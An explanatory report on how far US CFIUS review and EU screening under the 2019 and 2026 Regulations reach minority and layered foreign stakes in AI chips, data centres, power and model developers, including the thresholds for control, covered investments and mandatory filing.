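# The Reach of US and EU Foreign-Investment Screening over Layered Investments in AI

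## How investment screening works, and what a layered AI investment looks like

Investment screening is government review of foreign investments for security risks. A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, prohibition, or an order to sell what the investor has already bought. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body chaired by the Treasury, conducts US reviews. In the European Union, each of the 27 member states screens investments in its own territory within a common framework set by EU law.

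In a takeover, the familiar case, a foreign company buys a domestic one and runs it. An investor in artificial intelligence (AI) may instead hold a tenth of a data-centre operator, a smaller piece of a chip designer and a share of the power station that supplies them both, without controlling any of the three. Cross-sector influence is influence that comes from positions in several of the industries AI depends on, rather than from control of one company. The investor may also hold each position through a chain of other companies and funds, which makes the investment a layered structure. It is harder to determine whether American and European screening can reach such an investor than whether it can stop a takeover.

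### Why governments screen

Neither government wants to keep foreign money out in general, but ownership brings more than a claim on profits. An owner may see technical documents, appoint directors, or decide which customers come first in a shortage. CFIUS's annual report to Congress for 2025 lists the kinds of business where this is a concern, including those that hold sensitive data about Americans, those open to sabotage or espionage, makers of technology with military uses, and suppliers with few competitors to replace them. EU policy papers add the "weaponisation of economic dependencies", meaning that a foreign government could use a company it partly owns to put pressure on a country that relies on that company.

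Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026) reports that on 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo Corporation to undo its purchase of a chip business from EMCORE, an aerospace and defence company in New Jersey. The purchase, made on 30 April 2024, included a semiconductor plant. HieFo is a Delaware corporation, but a Chinese citizen co-founded it and leads it. Its American incorporation did not protect the deal, nor did the twenty months that had passed since the sale.

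### Who decides, and under which laws

CFIUS reviews investments and can negotiate or impose conditions on them, but only the President can prohibit an investment. An executive order created CFIUS in 1975. Congress gave the President the power to block foreign takeovers in 1988, through the Exon-Florio amendment, largely out of concern over Japanese purchases of defence firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2025). A 2007 act established the committee in law, after a company from the United Arab Emirates tried to buy operations at six American ports.

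Before the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) became law on 13 August 2018, CFIUS looked for foreign control of an American business. FIRRMA matters for small stakes in AI companies because it added certain investments that fall short of control, if the business deals in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. CFIUS has applied the main regulations under the act since 13 February 2020.

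The EU started later and gave its central institutions less power. The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so Regulation (EU) 2019/452 (the 2019 Regulation) set up a mechanism for member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive, to exchange information and opinions on foreign investments. It did not require any state to screen them. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) reports that Greece adopted a screening mechanism only in May 2025, that Croatia and Cyprus still had none when negotiations on a reform opened that June, and that Bulgaria had no system for applying its rules. Cleary Trade Watch (2025) notes that the Commission counted 25 of the 27 member states as active by October 2025. The remaining gaps affected the other states because an investor could enter the single market through a country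 that did not screen.

The European Union reformed its screening rules with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (the 2026 Regulation), which requires every member state to screen foreign investments. It also sets a common minimum scope, meaning the kinds of target for which an investor must obtain approval before completing the deal. During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted the Commission to decide cases that affect more than one member state. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, refused, and the final text allows the Commission to issue only non-binding opinions.

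The 2026 Regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, the 2019 Regulation applies, along with any additional national rules. The new law does not cover investments completed by 17 January 2028 or those an authority is already screening on that day, so a portfolio assembled before then will not come under it simply because the date has passed.

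### The life of a case in the United States

Most filings are voluntary. The law requires one only in select cases, chiefly when the target works with certain critical technologies or when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business. Investors still have a reason to file voluntarily, because a deal that CFIUS has cleared gets a "safe harbor", meaning the government will not normally reopen it. A deal that nobody filed stays open to review indefinitely.

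The parties can file either a declaration or a longer notice. A declaration is generally no more than five pages, and CFIUS must respond to it within 30 days. CFIUS may clear the deal or ask for a notice, which starts a 45-day review. During the review, the Director of National Intelligence supplies an analysis of the threat, and CFIUS weighs the threat from the investor, the vulnerability of the business, and the consequences for national security if someone exploited that vulnerability.

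If CFIUS has not settled the matter within 45 days, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more, with a further 15 in extraordinary circumstances. CFIUS and the parties may spend much of this time negotiating mitigation measures, the conditions on which CFIUS will clear a deal. An investor might agree to stay away from certain technology, accept a government-approved security officer, or limit its contact with the business. Parties who run out of time can withdraw their notice, with CFIUS's consent, and file again, which restarts the deadlines. The deadlines are also paused when Congress lets funding lapse, and the lapses of late 2025 and early 2026 held up active cases for more than 120 days in total.

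If no condition would adequately address the national security risk, CFIUS refers the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. To prohibit the deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens to impair national security, and conclude that no other law gives adequate power to deal with the risk.

Few cases reach a presidential decision. CFIUS received 207 notices and 140 declarations of reviewable deals in 2025. It opened investigations into 114 of the notices and cleared 15 after reaching mitigation agreements. Parties withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They abandoned the deal in seven other cases, either because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed. Presidents issued nine decisions in the ten years to 2025, while CFIUS received 2,263 notices, so the number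 of prohibitions alone is a poor measure of how much the system stops or changes. The Congressional Research Service counted nine presidential blocks between 1990 and May 2025, two of which the government ultimately did not enforce.

CFIUS filings are confidential by law, and the U.S. Treasury says that CFIUS will not publicly confirm or deny that it has received one. The lack of an announcement about a foreign stake in an AI company is therefore not evidence that the stake escaped review.

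### The life of a case in the European Union

To invest in the EU, an investor files with the country where the target is established, or with several countries if the deal has targets in several. National procedures still differ. For example, only some states let the investor complete a purchase before clearance. From January 2028, every state must run a first review of no more than 45 calendar days and, where necessary, an in-depth investigation. Wolters Kluwer points out that the 2026 Regulation sets no time limit for the investigation.

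If a foreign government controls the investor and the target falls within the common minimum scope, the host country must notify the Commission and the other member states within 15 days of the filing. Many sovereign investors in AI will meet these conditions. Other member states normally have 20 days from the notification to comment and the Commission has 30 to give an opinion, with more time if either asks for further information. The host must give these views "due consideration" and explain any disagreement in writing, but it alone makes the decision.

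If the host finds a likely threat to security or public order, it can approve the investment subject to mitigating measures, such as changes to the investor's voting rights or limits on the investor's access to technology. It may prohibit the investment, or order the investor to unwind it, only if no milder measure would address the risk.

National authorities reviewed 3,136 transactions in 2024, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. Sweden's first full year of screening inflated that total with many filings that turned out to be harmless or out of scope. The cooperation mechanism handled 477 filings in the same year, according to Cleary Trade Watch. Most screening in Europe therefore takes place within a single country. This is a weakness when an investor spreads its holdings across several countries, because each authority starts from the individual deal it is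 reviewing.

### Shares, funds and vehicles

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote on matters such as the election of directors, but a company can separate the two. The percentage alone does not show how much influence a stake brings. An investor may hold a fifth of the equity entirely in non-voting shares, and a shareholder with three per cent may have a contractual right to a board seat, to confidential information, or to veto the sale of the business.

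A holding company exists mainly to own shares in other companies. An investor can use a chain of holding companies to control a company while having only a small economic share in it. Suppose A owns 51 per cent of B, B owns 51 per cent of C, and C owns 51 per cent of D, and a simple majority is enough to control each company. A's share of D's profits is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 13 per cent, yet A can decide what D does. Under a rule that counted only economic share, A would look like a minor investor in D.

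An investment fund pools money from many investors. Usually, a general partner manages the fund and chooses its investments, while limited partners supply most of the money and take no part in management. A fund often creates a special purpose vehicle, a company or partnership that holds a single investment or a small set of them. Ordinary reasons for this include tax, liability and letting several investors share one deal. The vehicle also adds a legal entity between the target and the final owner. CFIUS advises parties that it does not regard special purpose vehicles and other shell companies as the actual parties in interest, and expects parties to identify the actual ones in their notice.

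A sovereign wealth fund invests on behalf of a state. Norway, Singapore and several Gulf states run large ones. Such a fund may seek only financial returns, and its managers may operate without interference from ministers, but its beneficial owner (the person or body that ultimately owns or benefits from the investment) is a government. The fund can buy shares directly, become a limited partner in someone else's fund, or do both.

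### What AI depends on, and one chain of owners

Six industries matter here: energy, data centres, chips, data, models and applications. CFIUS sorts its cases by standard business codes that predate the AI boom, so its figures show only roughly how often foreign investments in these industries come before it.

| Industry | What AI takes from it | Nearest CFIUS category | Notices in 2023, 2024, 2025 |
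|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity for computing and cooling | Electric power generation, transmission and distribution | 20, 11, 7 |
| Data centres | Buildings and servers where models train and run | Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 1, 5, 6 |
| Chips | Processors and memory | Semiconductors and other electronic components | 16, 4, 17 |
| Data | Text, images and records for training and use | No separate category | – |
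| Models | Trained systems that other products build on | No separate category | – |
| Applications | Products that put models to work | Software publishers | 20, 19, 20 |

The counts leave out declarations and include deals that the parties withdrew and filed again, so the jump in chip notices in 2025 need not mean four times as many deals. They also cover a lot of business unrelated to AI. Because of the missing rows, the statistics don't show how many AI model developers CFIUS has looked at.

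The security concern differs by industry. For a power company, the concern is an interruption of supply. According to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), data centres combine several risks because they hold concentrated sensitive data, house advanced export-controlled chips and rely on control systems that an intruder could manipulate.

In a hypothetical layered investment, a government owns a sovereign wealth fund, which owns a holding company in Luxembourg. The holding company is a limited partner in an investment fund and supplies 60 per cent of its money; the general partner is a firm in New York. The investment fund owns a special purpose vehicle in Delaware, which owns 10 per cent of the voting shares in a company that runs data centres in Virginia.

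Ignoring fees, the government has a 6 per cent economic interest in the data centres (60 per cent of 10 per cent). On paper it has no votes there, because the New York firm decides how the vehicle votes. The only shareholder on the data-centre company's own list is a Delaware company. This could all be innocent, but it would look different if a side agreement let the sovereign fund see the company's expansion plans or propose one of its directors.

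Now suppose the same government holds 8 per cent of a chip designer through a second chain, 20 per cent of a nearby power plant through a third, and some non-voting shares in a model developer that rents space in the data centres. It controls none of them, but it may learn that the developer is short of computing power before the market does, and it may have some influence over two or three of the developer's suppliers. The value of this information and influence depends on the rights attached to each stake, whether the developer could buy elsewhere, and whether the government would ever use its position.

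### Five questions for any investment

Screening law separates the power to review an investment from the assessment of its risk. An authority that is very concerned about supply chains still cannot review a particular share purchase if the purchase fails the legal test that comes before any risk assessment. How far screening reaches depends on five questions.

1. Is the target covered? A data centre or a chip designer may fall within a sensitive category where the maker of an AI application does not, and the categories differ between the United States and the EU.

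2. Is the stake large enough? Size here includes rights as well as percentages. Ten per cent with no access and no say may escape a review that two per cent with a board seat would face.

3. Is the owner foreign? In the example, the buyer of record is a Delaware company under New York management. The answer depends on how far up the chain the law looks, and on whether it follows money or control.

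4. Can the authority consider separate stakes together? CFIUS counts several acquisitions in one supply chain among its concerns, and the 2026 Regulation lets the Commission give an opinion on two or more investments "taken together". Neither point settles whether stakes that are each too small to review become reviewable when someone adds them up.

5. Will the authority find out? Many American filings are voluntary, and a layered structure can hide the final owner even from an official who is looking. Legal power over an investment is of little use to an authority that does not know the investment exists.

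## Which AI companies and suppliers are covered

Under US rules, which companies are covered depends on how much the foreign investor is buying. If the investor would gain control, CFIUS can review the purchase of a US business in any sector. The federal regulations in force in February 2026, as reproduced on the site CustomsMobile, define a US business as any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whatever the nationality of the people who control it. This includes chatbot makers and data-centre landlords. A foreign company does not qualify if it only exports or licenses technology to American customers and has no staff or assets in the country. An overseas developer that sells access to its model over the internet may therefore not be a US business, even if it has millions of American users.

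If the investor stops short of control, CFIUS can review the investment only when the target is a TID US business (the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data) and the stake carries certain rights, such as a board seat. A company is a TID US business if it does any one of three things:

- it produces, designs, tests, manufactures, fabricates or develops a critical technology;
- it performs a specified function, usually owning or operating, for a specified kind of infrastructure;
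- it maintains or collects sensitive personal data of US citizens, directly or through someone else.

The definition applies to the company as a whole, so a firm with a single controlled product is covered even if the rest of its business is harmless. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the definition, so an AI company qualifies because of something more specific that it makes, runs or holds.

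### Critical technologies and the export lists

CFIUS identifies critical technologies using other departments' export-control lists rather than its own, according to eCFR's *Critical technologies*, part of the government's online edition of the regulations. These lists cover weapons and defence services, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and toxins, and "emerging and foundational technologies" that the Commerce Department controls under section 1758 of a 2018 export law. Items on the Commerce Control List, the main American list of civilian goods, software and know-how with military uses, count only if the government controls them under a multilateral agreement, or for reasons of regional stability or surreptitious listening.

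The Commerce Control List classifies advanced AI chips under entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, and controls both for regional stability. A company that designs leading AI processors is therefore a TID US business, but one that designs simple controllers for washing machines may well not be, because many ordinary chips are not covered by an entry that meets the test.

Buying a critical technology does not make the buyer a TID US business. In one of the regulation's examples, which FindLaw reproduces, a manufacturer does not qualify when it buys a controlled component, checks only that it fits, and builds it into a product that is not itself controlled. By the same reasoning, a developer that fills a data hall with purchased AI processors does not produce or develop them. In another example, a company that last manufactured a controlled item six months ago still qualifies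 because it has kept the equipment and know-how.

### Model weights: on the list and off again

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model, so a government might want to control weights as it controls chips. The Commerce Control List included an entry for weights for 22 months, but the US government never enforced it.

The entry came from the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. Under classification number 4E091, the rule covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, but not models whose weights anyone can download. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls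 on advanced semiconductors*, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that same May that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from industry and American allies. The announcement did not change the text of the control list. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, changed how officials review licence applications for certain chip exports but also left the list unchanged.

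The export control on AI model weights formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule, which uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" throughout, is mainly about foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed entry 4E091, which covered the weights. The chip entries remain. According to the Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury, which chairs CFIUS, and the National Security Council.

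As of December 2026, developing a frontier model does not in itself make a company a TID US business. The position before 19 November is less clear. The AI Diffusion Rule imposed its worldwide licence requirement on grounds of regional stability, one of the grounds that make a listed item a critical technology. On a literal reading, a developer with covered weights was making a critical technology from January 2025 until the rescission, even while BIS declined to enforce the control. CFIUS cases are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee read the definition that way when foreign investors bought stakes in that period.

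Congress expected the link between the two systems to widen CFIUS's reach over time. Linklaters' *“Emerging and Foundational Technologies” Update* explains that FIRRMA relied on the Commerce Department to add new technologies under section 1758, and that each addition would also become a critical technology for CFIUS. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Established on Four Emerging and Foundational Technologies* describes one batch: two semiconductor materials, a technology for gas turbines, and software for designing chips with a particular advanced transistor. The software matters to AI because chip designers depend on it, but none of the four is a model. The link also works in reverse, as 4E091 shows. When Commerce withdrew an export rule that industry and allies disliked, CFIUS lost a ground for reviewing small stakes in model developers, even though its own regulations had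 not changed.

### How a model developer can still qualify

Personal data is the most likely reason for an AI company to be covered. The regulation applies to identifiable data in ten categories, including health, location, biometric templates, and data that could reveal financial distress. A company normally has to have held such data on more than one million people at some point in the preceding twelve months. The threshold applies to all the categories combined, so financial data on 400,000 people and health data on another 700,000 are enough.

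A smaller company qualifies if it has a "demonstrated business objective" of holding data on more than one million people and the data is an integrated part of its main product. The regulation gives the example of a mapping start-up that tells investors it expects a million subscribers within two years. No minimum applies to a company that tailors its products to agencies with intelligence, national security or homeland security duties, or to their staff. Identifiable genetic test results also count, however few people they concern.

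These categories fit a chatbot imperfectly. The private-messages category covers communications "between or among users" of a product whose main purposes include connecting them, so it probably excludes a conversation between one person and a chatbot. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, and the health category does not require that the company asked for the information. A developer with tens of millions of consumer accounts, each tied to an email address, very likely holds health data on more than a million identifiable people. Training data is harder to classify. The regulation excludes matters of public record, "such as court records or other government records", but it is unclear whether that exclusion covers personal details copied from ordinary web pages.

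A developer can also qualify if it designs its own processors and they meet the criteria for a listed chip, or if it builds something on the munitions list. A developer falls outside all of these routes if it sells only to businesses, holds little personal data, and trains on rented machines with other companies' chips. A foreign investor could take a minority stake in such a developer, with a board seat and access to technical information, and CFIUS could review the investment only if the stake amounted to control.

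### Data centres and power stations in the United States

Appendix A to the CFIUS regulation lists the covered infrastructure. The January 2020 version on GovInfo mentions data centres once, in an entry for companies that own or operate a data centre on the same site as a submarine cable landing point or landing station. That entry does not cover an inland data centre where a developer trains its models, however large it is.

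An inland operator may be covered in other ways. It qualifies if it owns or operates an internet exchange point (a place where networks connect to exchange traffic) that supports public peering, though a company that only maintains the building around one does not. It may qualify if it provides a telecommunications or information service directly to a military site identified in the regulations. It may also qualify because of the data it holds for customers. In one example in the regulations, a contractor collects and stores patients' medical information on its own servers for a device maker, and both companies are TID US businesses. A cloud provider that stores health records for a hospital group is in a similar position. A landlord that supplies only floor space, cooling and electricity can more plausibly argue that it maintains no data.

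Appendix A covers electricity in much more detail. It includes companies that own or operate systems, including power stations, that form part of the bulk-power system, which is roughly the interconnected high-voltage grid and the generation that keeps it reliable. It also includes storage physically connected to that system, facilities that supply power directly to identified military sites, and interstate gas pipelines at least 20 inches across. Companies that make or service the bulk-power system's industrial control systems are also covered. Judging by the regulation's example of a water utility, the maker of an off-the-shelf program used as one component of such a control system probably is not.

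A foreign investor with a board seat at a grid-connected power station has invested in a TID US business, but the same seat at the data centre that buys the electricity may not be subject to review. A plant built only to serve a data centre, with no connection to the grid, might also fall outside review, since it would be hard to describe as part of the bulk-power system.

### The common minimum scope in the European Union

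The 2019 Regulation mentions AI only among the factors that governments may consider when assessing risk, so coverage depends on national law until 17 January 2028. Every member state now has some screening mechanism. Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation Reaches the Finish Line* (2026) notes that the law in Cyprus took effect on 2 April 2026.

After that date, the common minimum scope in Article 4(15) of the European Union's 2026 Regulation will apply. It includes companies that develop, produce or sell items on the EU's dual-use export list, so EU screening is also tied to export controls. The scope lists chips and AI separately and treats them very differently.

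Annex I covers chips broadly. It includes the design of processors, memory and other semiconductors, the software for designing them, fabrication, packaging, manufacturing equipment, and materials such as speciality chemicals, rare gases and wafers. It sets no minimum performance, so a European company that designs controller chips for washing machines is covered, although a similar US company might not be a TID US business.

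To be covered, an AI company must research or develop the technology. Production is enough for a chip company, but Article 4(15) does not list it for AI. The technology must also relate to a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) that either is suitable for developing space or defence applications or carries "systemic risk" under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Technology related to AI systems built on such a model also qualifies.

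### The compute threshold in the AI Act

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators can establish with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes high-impact capabilities when the total computation used in training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The Commission can change this figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

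A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (each number the model learns) per token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the threshold. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. A developer must notify the Commission when its model meets the threshold, but can argue that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk.

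The AI Act uses this figure to decide which developers owe extra safety duties, and the 2026 Regulation adopts it to decide which investors need permission. It works less well for the second purpose, because investors cannot see a company's training computation from outside and have to ask. A company can also cross the threshold after the investment. If a foreign fund buys a fifth of a company whose largest model took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and a year later the company uses the money to train one above the threshold, nothing in Article 4(15) requires the fund to seek approval for the stake it already holds. An authority could argue that the company was already developing the larger model when the fund invested. That argument might fail, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

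A&O Shearman's *EU adopts mandatory foreign investment screening overhaul* calls the mandatory AI scope "reasonably narrow" but says its reach will depend on national implementation. The wording allows a much broader reading. General-purpose models are adaptable by definition, and Annex I requires only that the technology be suitable for defence or space, whether or not the developer sells to an army or intends to. The reference to systems "based on such models" could also cover a small company that builds a legal research tool on someone else's frontier model, because the tool is an AI system based on a model with systemic risk. Thousands of software companies will be covered if national authorities take that view, but only a few if they require the company to work on the underlying model.

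Annex III of the 2026 Regulation also lists "AI-enabled systems" under robotics. Officials use that list only when assessing the risk of an investment, and it does not create a duty to seek approval.

### Cloud and energy companies in Europe

A company in energy, transport or digital infrastructure falls within the common minimum scope only if the member state where it is established considers it critical. The state decides this through a targeted assessment of the company's services and their importance to national security and "vital societal functions". The Regulation's recitals list cloud providers, public communications networks, energy storage and gas transmission operators as examples of companies to assess. Member states keep discretion over the result and must reassess it regularly. A company must be able to find out whether it is considered critical, if necessary by contacting the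 authority.

This is more flexible than the American appendix. A government could designate a large inland data centre because hospitals or ministries rely on it. Training a commercial model less clearly counts as a vital societal function, so a site that does nothing else might not qualify even if the country's leading developer depends on it. Neighbouring states could also treat similar sites differently. A&O Shearman reports that Belgium, France and Italy already define their energy, transport and digital sectors broadly, while Germany and the Netherlands will have to reconsider whether their existing lists are sufficient.

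### National lists that name AI

Member states may screen more than the common minimum, and several have named AI in their own laws for years. These laws differ in which AI companies they cover.

Since 2021, the list in Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance has covered AI companies based on what their products could do. It includes companies that develop or manufacture AI goods usable for automated cyberattacks, for imitating people to spread disinformation, or for certain kinds of surveillance, such as remote biometric identification suited to internal repression. Model size does not matter, so a ten-person company with a good voice-cloning product could qualify even if its model falls far below the threshold in the AI Act.

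France lists artificial intelligence among its critical technologies without defining it further, but the rule covers only research and development intended for use in one of the sensitive activities listed elsewhere in the code, such as defence or the supply of energy and water. A company that develops AI for fashion retailers could reasonably argue that the rule does not cover it.

Italy also names AI in its "golden power" rules, which let the government veto deals in strategic sectors or attach conditions to them. A 2023 decree-law extended these powers to transactions within a single corporate group when the assets concern AI and a party from outside the EU is involved. This matters for layered structures because an owner can move a company between its own subsidiaries without selling it to anyone new.

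An investor in European AI therefore cannot rely on the common minimum scope alone, even after January 2028, because the three countries have each extended it in different ways.

### Five companies under both laws

CFIUS could review a foreign takeover of any company below that is a US business. The table covers non-controlling stakes, which are the harder case under US rules, and the European duty to obtain prior approval. It leaves out the rights the investor receives.

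| Target | Is it a TID US business? | Is it in the EU's common minimum scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model developer | Not because of its weights; yes if it holds enough sensitive personal data, designs listed chips or makes defence items | Yes, if it researches or develops models with systemic risk |
| Chip designer | Yes, if its chips meet the export-control test | Yes, whatever the performance of its chips |
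| Data-centre owner | Yes at a submarine cable landing; elsewhere only through another route, such as stored data | Only if the member state considers it critical |
| Power supplier | Yes, if it owns or operates part of the bulk-power system | Only if the member state considers it critical |
| Firm that only deploys AI | Only because of its data or some other part of its business | No, unless it develops systems of its own on a covered model |

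The hypothetical government has stakes in a data-centre company in Virginia, a chip designer, a nearby power plant and a model developer. In the United States, the chip designer is a TID US business if its products are advanced enough, and so is the power plant if it serves the grid. The developer probably qualifies if it has a popular consumer product. The data-centre company, which connects the other three, is the most likely not to qualify. If the four companies were in the EU, the chip designer would be covered without further inquiry. Coverage of the developer would depend on the size or purpose of its models, and coverage of the data centres and power plant on assessments by their host governments.

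Neither the American data test nor the European AI test measures how much a company that only deploys AI depends on it. An insurer that uses a purchased model to settle claims may be a TID US business because it holds medical records on five million Americans. A logistics company may use the same model to run half a country's freight while holding almost no personal data. The logistics company's dependence on AI could matter more to security than the insurer's.

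### The case for and against narrow lists

The case for short, specific lists is largely practical. An investor can check a list before signing, and a chip company usually knows whether it is covered because it already has to classify its products for export. Young technology companies fund research by selling minority stakes, so they would be hurt most if every funding round had to wait for government clearance. Officials would also have to read many harmless filings, as Sweden's did.

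European governments also face a legal constraint, because the recitals to the 2026 Regulation require any restriction on investment to be proportionate and to address a "genuine and sufficiently serious" threat to a fundamental interest of society. A government would struggle to show such a threat for every company with a chatbot on its website. Governments that keep their filing requirements narrow can still review some investments later. If a national law covers an investment but does not require prior approval, the authority must be able to open a review on its own initiative for at least 15 months after completion.

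However, lists soon become outdated in a field that changes quickly. US officials wrote the entry for data centres in 2020, and its focus on cable landings suggests they were more worried about intercepted traffic than lost computing capacity. The compute threshold can become both too broad and too narrow. As developers spend more on training, more models cross it, including some that are no longer near the frontier. As training methods improve, models below the threshold can do what once required a model above it, and a company can train a small model on the output of a large one at a fraction of the cost. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but an investor may have completed the purchase by then.

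The strongest objection to using a list to cover cross-sector influence is that it classifies each company by what it makes or holds. A data-centre company with one large tenant may have more leverage over that tenant than any chip designer does, and a list of technologies will miss that leverage. European governments can choose to consider such dependence when making designations, but the American appendix cannot account for it, however important the site.

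These gaps are specific, so a general duty to file for anything involving AI would be a poor remedy. Adding very large computing sites to the American list, defined by their power supply or number of listed chips, would cover the most obvious omission while keeping the certainty of a list. In Europe, guidance on what it means to develop a system "based on" a covered model would help more than a longer annex. Amending the AI entry in Annex I would probably need new legislation, because the delegated powers described in the recitals apply to the list used for risk assessment, not to Annex I. The Commission has until January 2031 to report on whether the common minimum scope needs changing. The US Commerce Department can move faster. It added model weights to the American list with one interim rule and removed them with another, which remains open for comment until 19 January 2027.

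## How small a stake can be reviewed

Neither US nor EU law sets a percentage below which a foreign stake is always exempt from review. CFIUS looks at the rights that come with the shares. Under the EU's 2026 Regulation, authorities will ask how far the investor can affect the company's decisions. Member states add their own percentage thresholds.

### Control without a majority

CFIUS can review any foreign investment that could give the investor control of a US business. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", whether or not anyone uses it. The power may come from votes, board seats, a special share, a contract or an informal agreement among shareholders to act together. A large minority shareholder can have control if the other shares are spread among many holders.

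The definition lists ten kinds of important matters, including selling the company's main assets, closing or moving a research site, approving the budget, issuing shares, starting or ending significant contracts, appointing senior managers, and setting the rules for confidential technical information. Some of these decisions directly affect who can build AI. For example, an investor who can stop a data-centre company from signing a large lease can influence which developer gets the space, even without helping to run the business day to day.

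Vetoes can amount to control, but minority shareholders need some vetoes to stop a majority owner from stripping the company. Six protections do not in themselves confer control:

- blocking a sale or pledge of all or substantially all the assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation;
- blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors or their affiliates;
- blocking company guarantees of those investors' debts;
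- buying enough new shares to keep the same percentage when the company issues more;
- blocking changes to the rights of the investor's own class of shares;
- blocking changes to the company's founding documents on any of these five points.

CFIUS judges protections outside the safe list case by case, and it can treat similar rights differently. The list includes a right to buy into a new share issue but not a right to veto the issue, and issuing shares is one of the ten important matters.

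The regulation's worked examples show how little the percentage settles.

| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent of the votes | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 per cent | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 per cent | One of seven board seats, plus the standard protections | No |
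| 20 per cent | Two of the standard protections, under an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

A foreign investor may buy up to 10 per cent of a company's votes without triggering a control review, but only if the purchase is solely for passive investment. Under *31 CFR 800.243* (CustomsMobile), a right to appoint a director removes this exemption. The investor also must not "develop any purpose other than passive investment", so a fund that buys 6 per cent as a passive investment and starts pressing management for changes a year later can no longer rely on the exemption.

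### Covered investments

An investor who stays clear of control can still face a review if the target is a TID US business (one with sensitive technology, infrastructure or data). FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment* sets no minimum size for the stake. The investment is a covered investment if it gives the foreign investor any one of the following:

- access to material non-public technical information that the company holds;
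- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate a member;
- any involvement, "other than through voting of shares", in substantive decisions about sensitive personal data, critical technologies or critical infrastructure.

A stake of even a fraction of one per cent can be reviewed if it comes with a board observer seat. Certain investors from closely allied countries are exempt.

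The test for a covered investment ignores influence that comes from voting, so a foreign investor who holds 12 per cent of the votes in a chip designer and has no other rights has not made one. CFIUS could review the purchase only by treating the votes as possible control. CustomsMobile's *§ 800.304 Transactions that are not covered investments* confirms that a stake without any of the listed rights is not a covered investment.

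"Material non-public technical information" covers only know-how about the design, location or operation of critical infrastructure, and information needed to make a critical technology. It excludes financial information about a company's performance. With no export control on model weights in force, a model developer may qualify as a TID US business only because it holds personal data. If so, an investor who sees its training methods, but has no board rights and no part in decisions about the data, would probably not have made a covered investment, because the methods are not needed to make anything on the list of critical technologies.

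In the hypothetical portfolio described earlier, the government's non-voting shares in the model developer fall outside the category unless a side agreement adds rights. The stake would not become reviewable if the developer merely told its investors that it was short of computing power, because that is commercial information. It would become reviewable if the government had a board observer's seat, even if the observer never spoke.

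### What CFIUS may review and what investors must file

Investors must notify CFIUS of only a small share of the deals it can review. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* requires a filing in two main cases, both limited to deals involving TID US businesses. In either case, the parties must file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

One duty to file with CFIUS depends on foreign government ownership. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, the investor must be buying at least 25 per cent of the votes in the US business, and a single foreign state must hold at least 49 per cent of the votes in the investor. A wholly state-owned fund could buy 24 per cent of an American power company and take a board seat without having to file on this ground. CFIUS could still review the purchase if it learned of it. Non-voting shares do not count towards either percentage.

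The other trigger, for critical technologies, has no minimum percentage. If the company would need US government authorisation to export its technology to the investor, the parties must file when the investor would gain control or make a covered investment. Most of the exceptions that let a company export without a licence do not remove the duty to file. A foreign investor who takes 3 per cent of an advanced chip designer and an observer's seat on its board must file if exporting the chips to the investor's country requires a licence, unless a specific exemption applies, such as the one for some American-managed funds.

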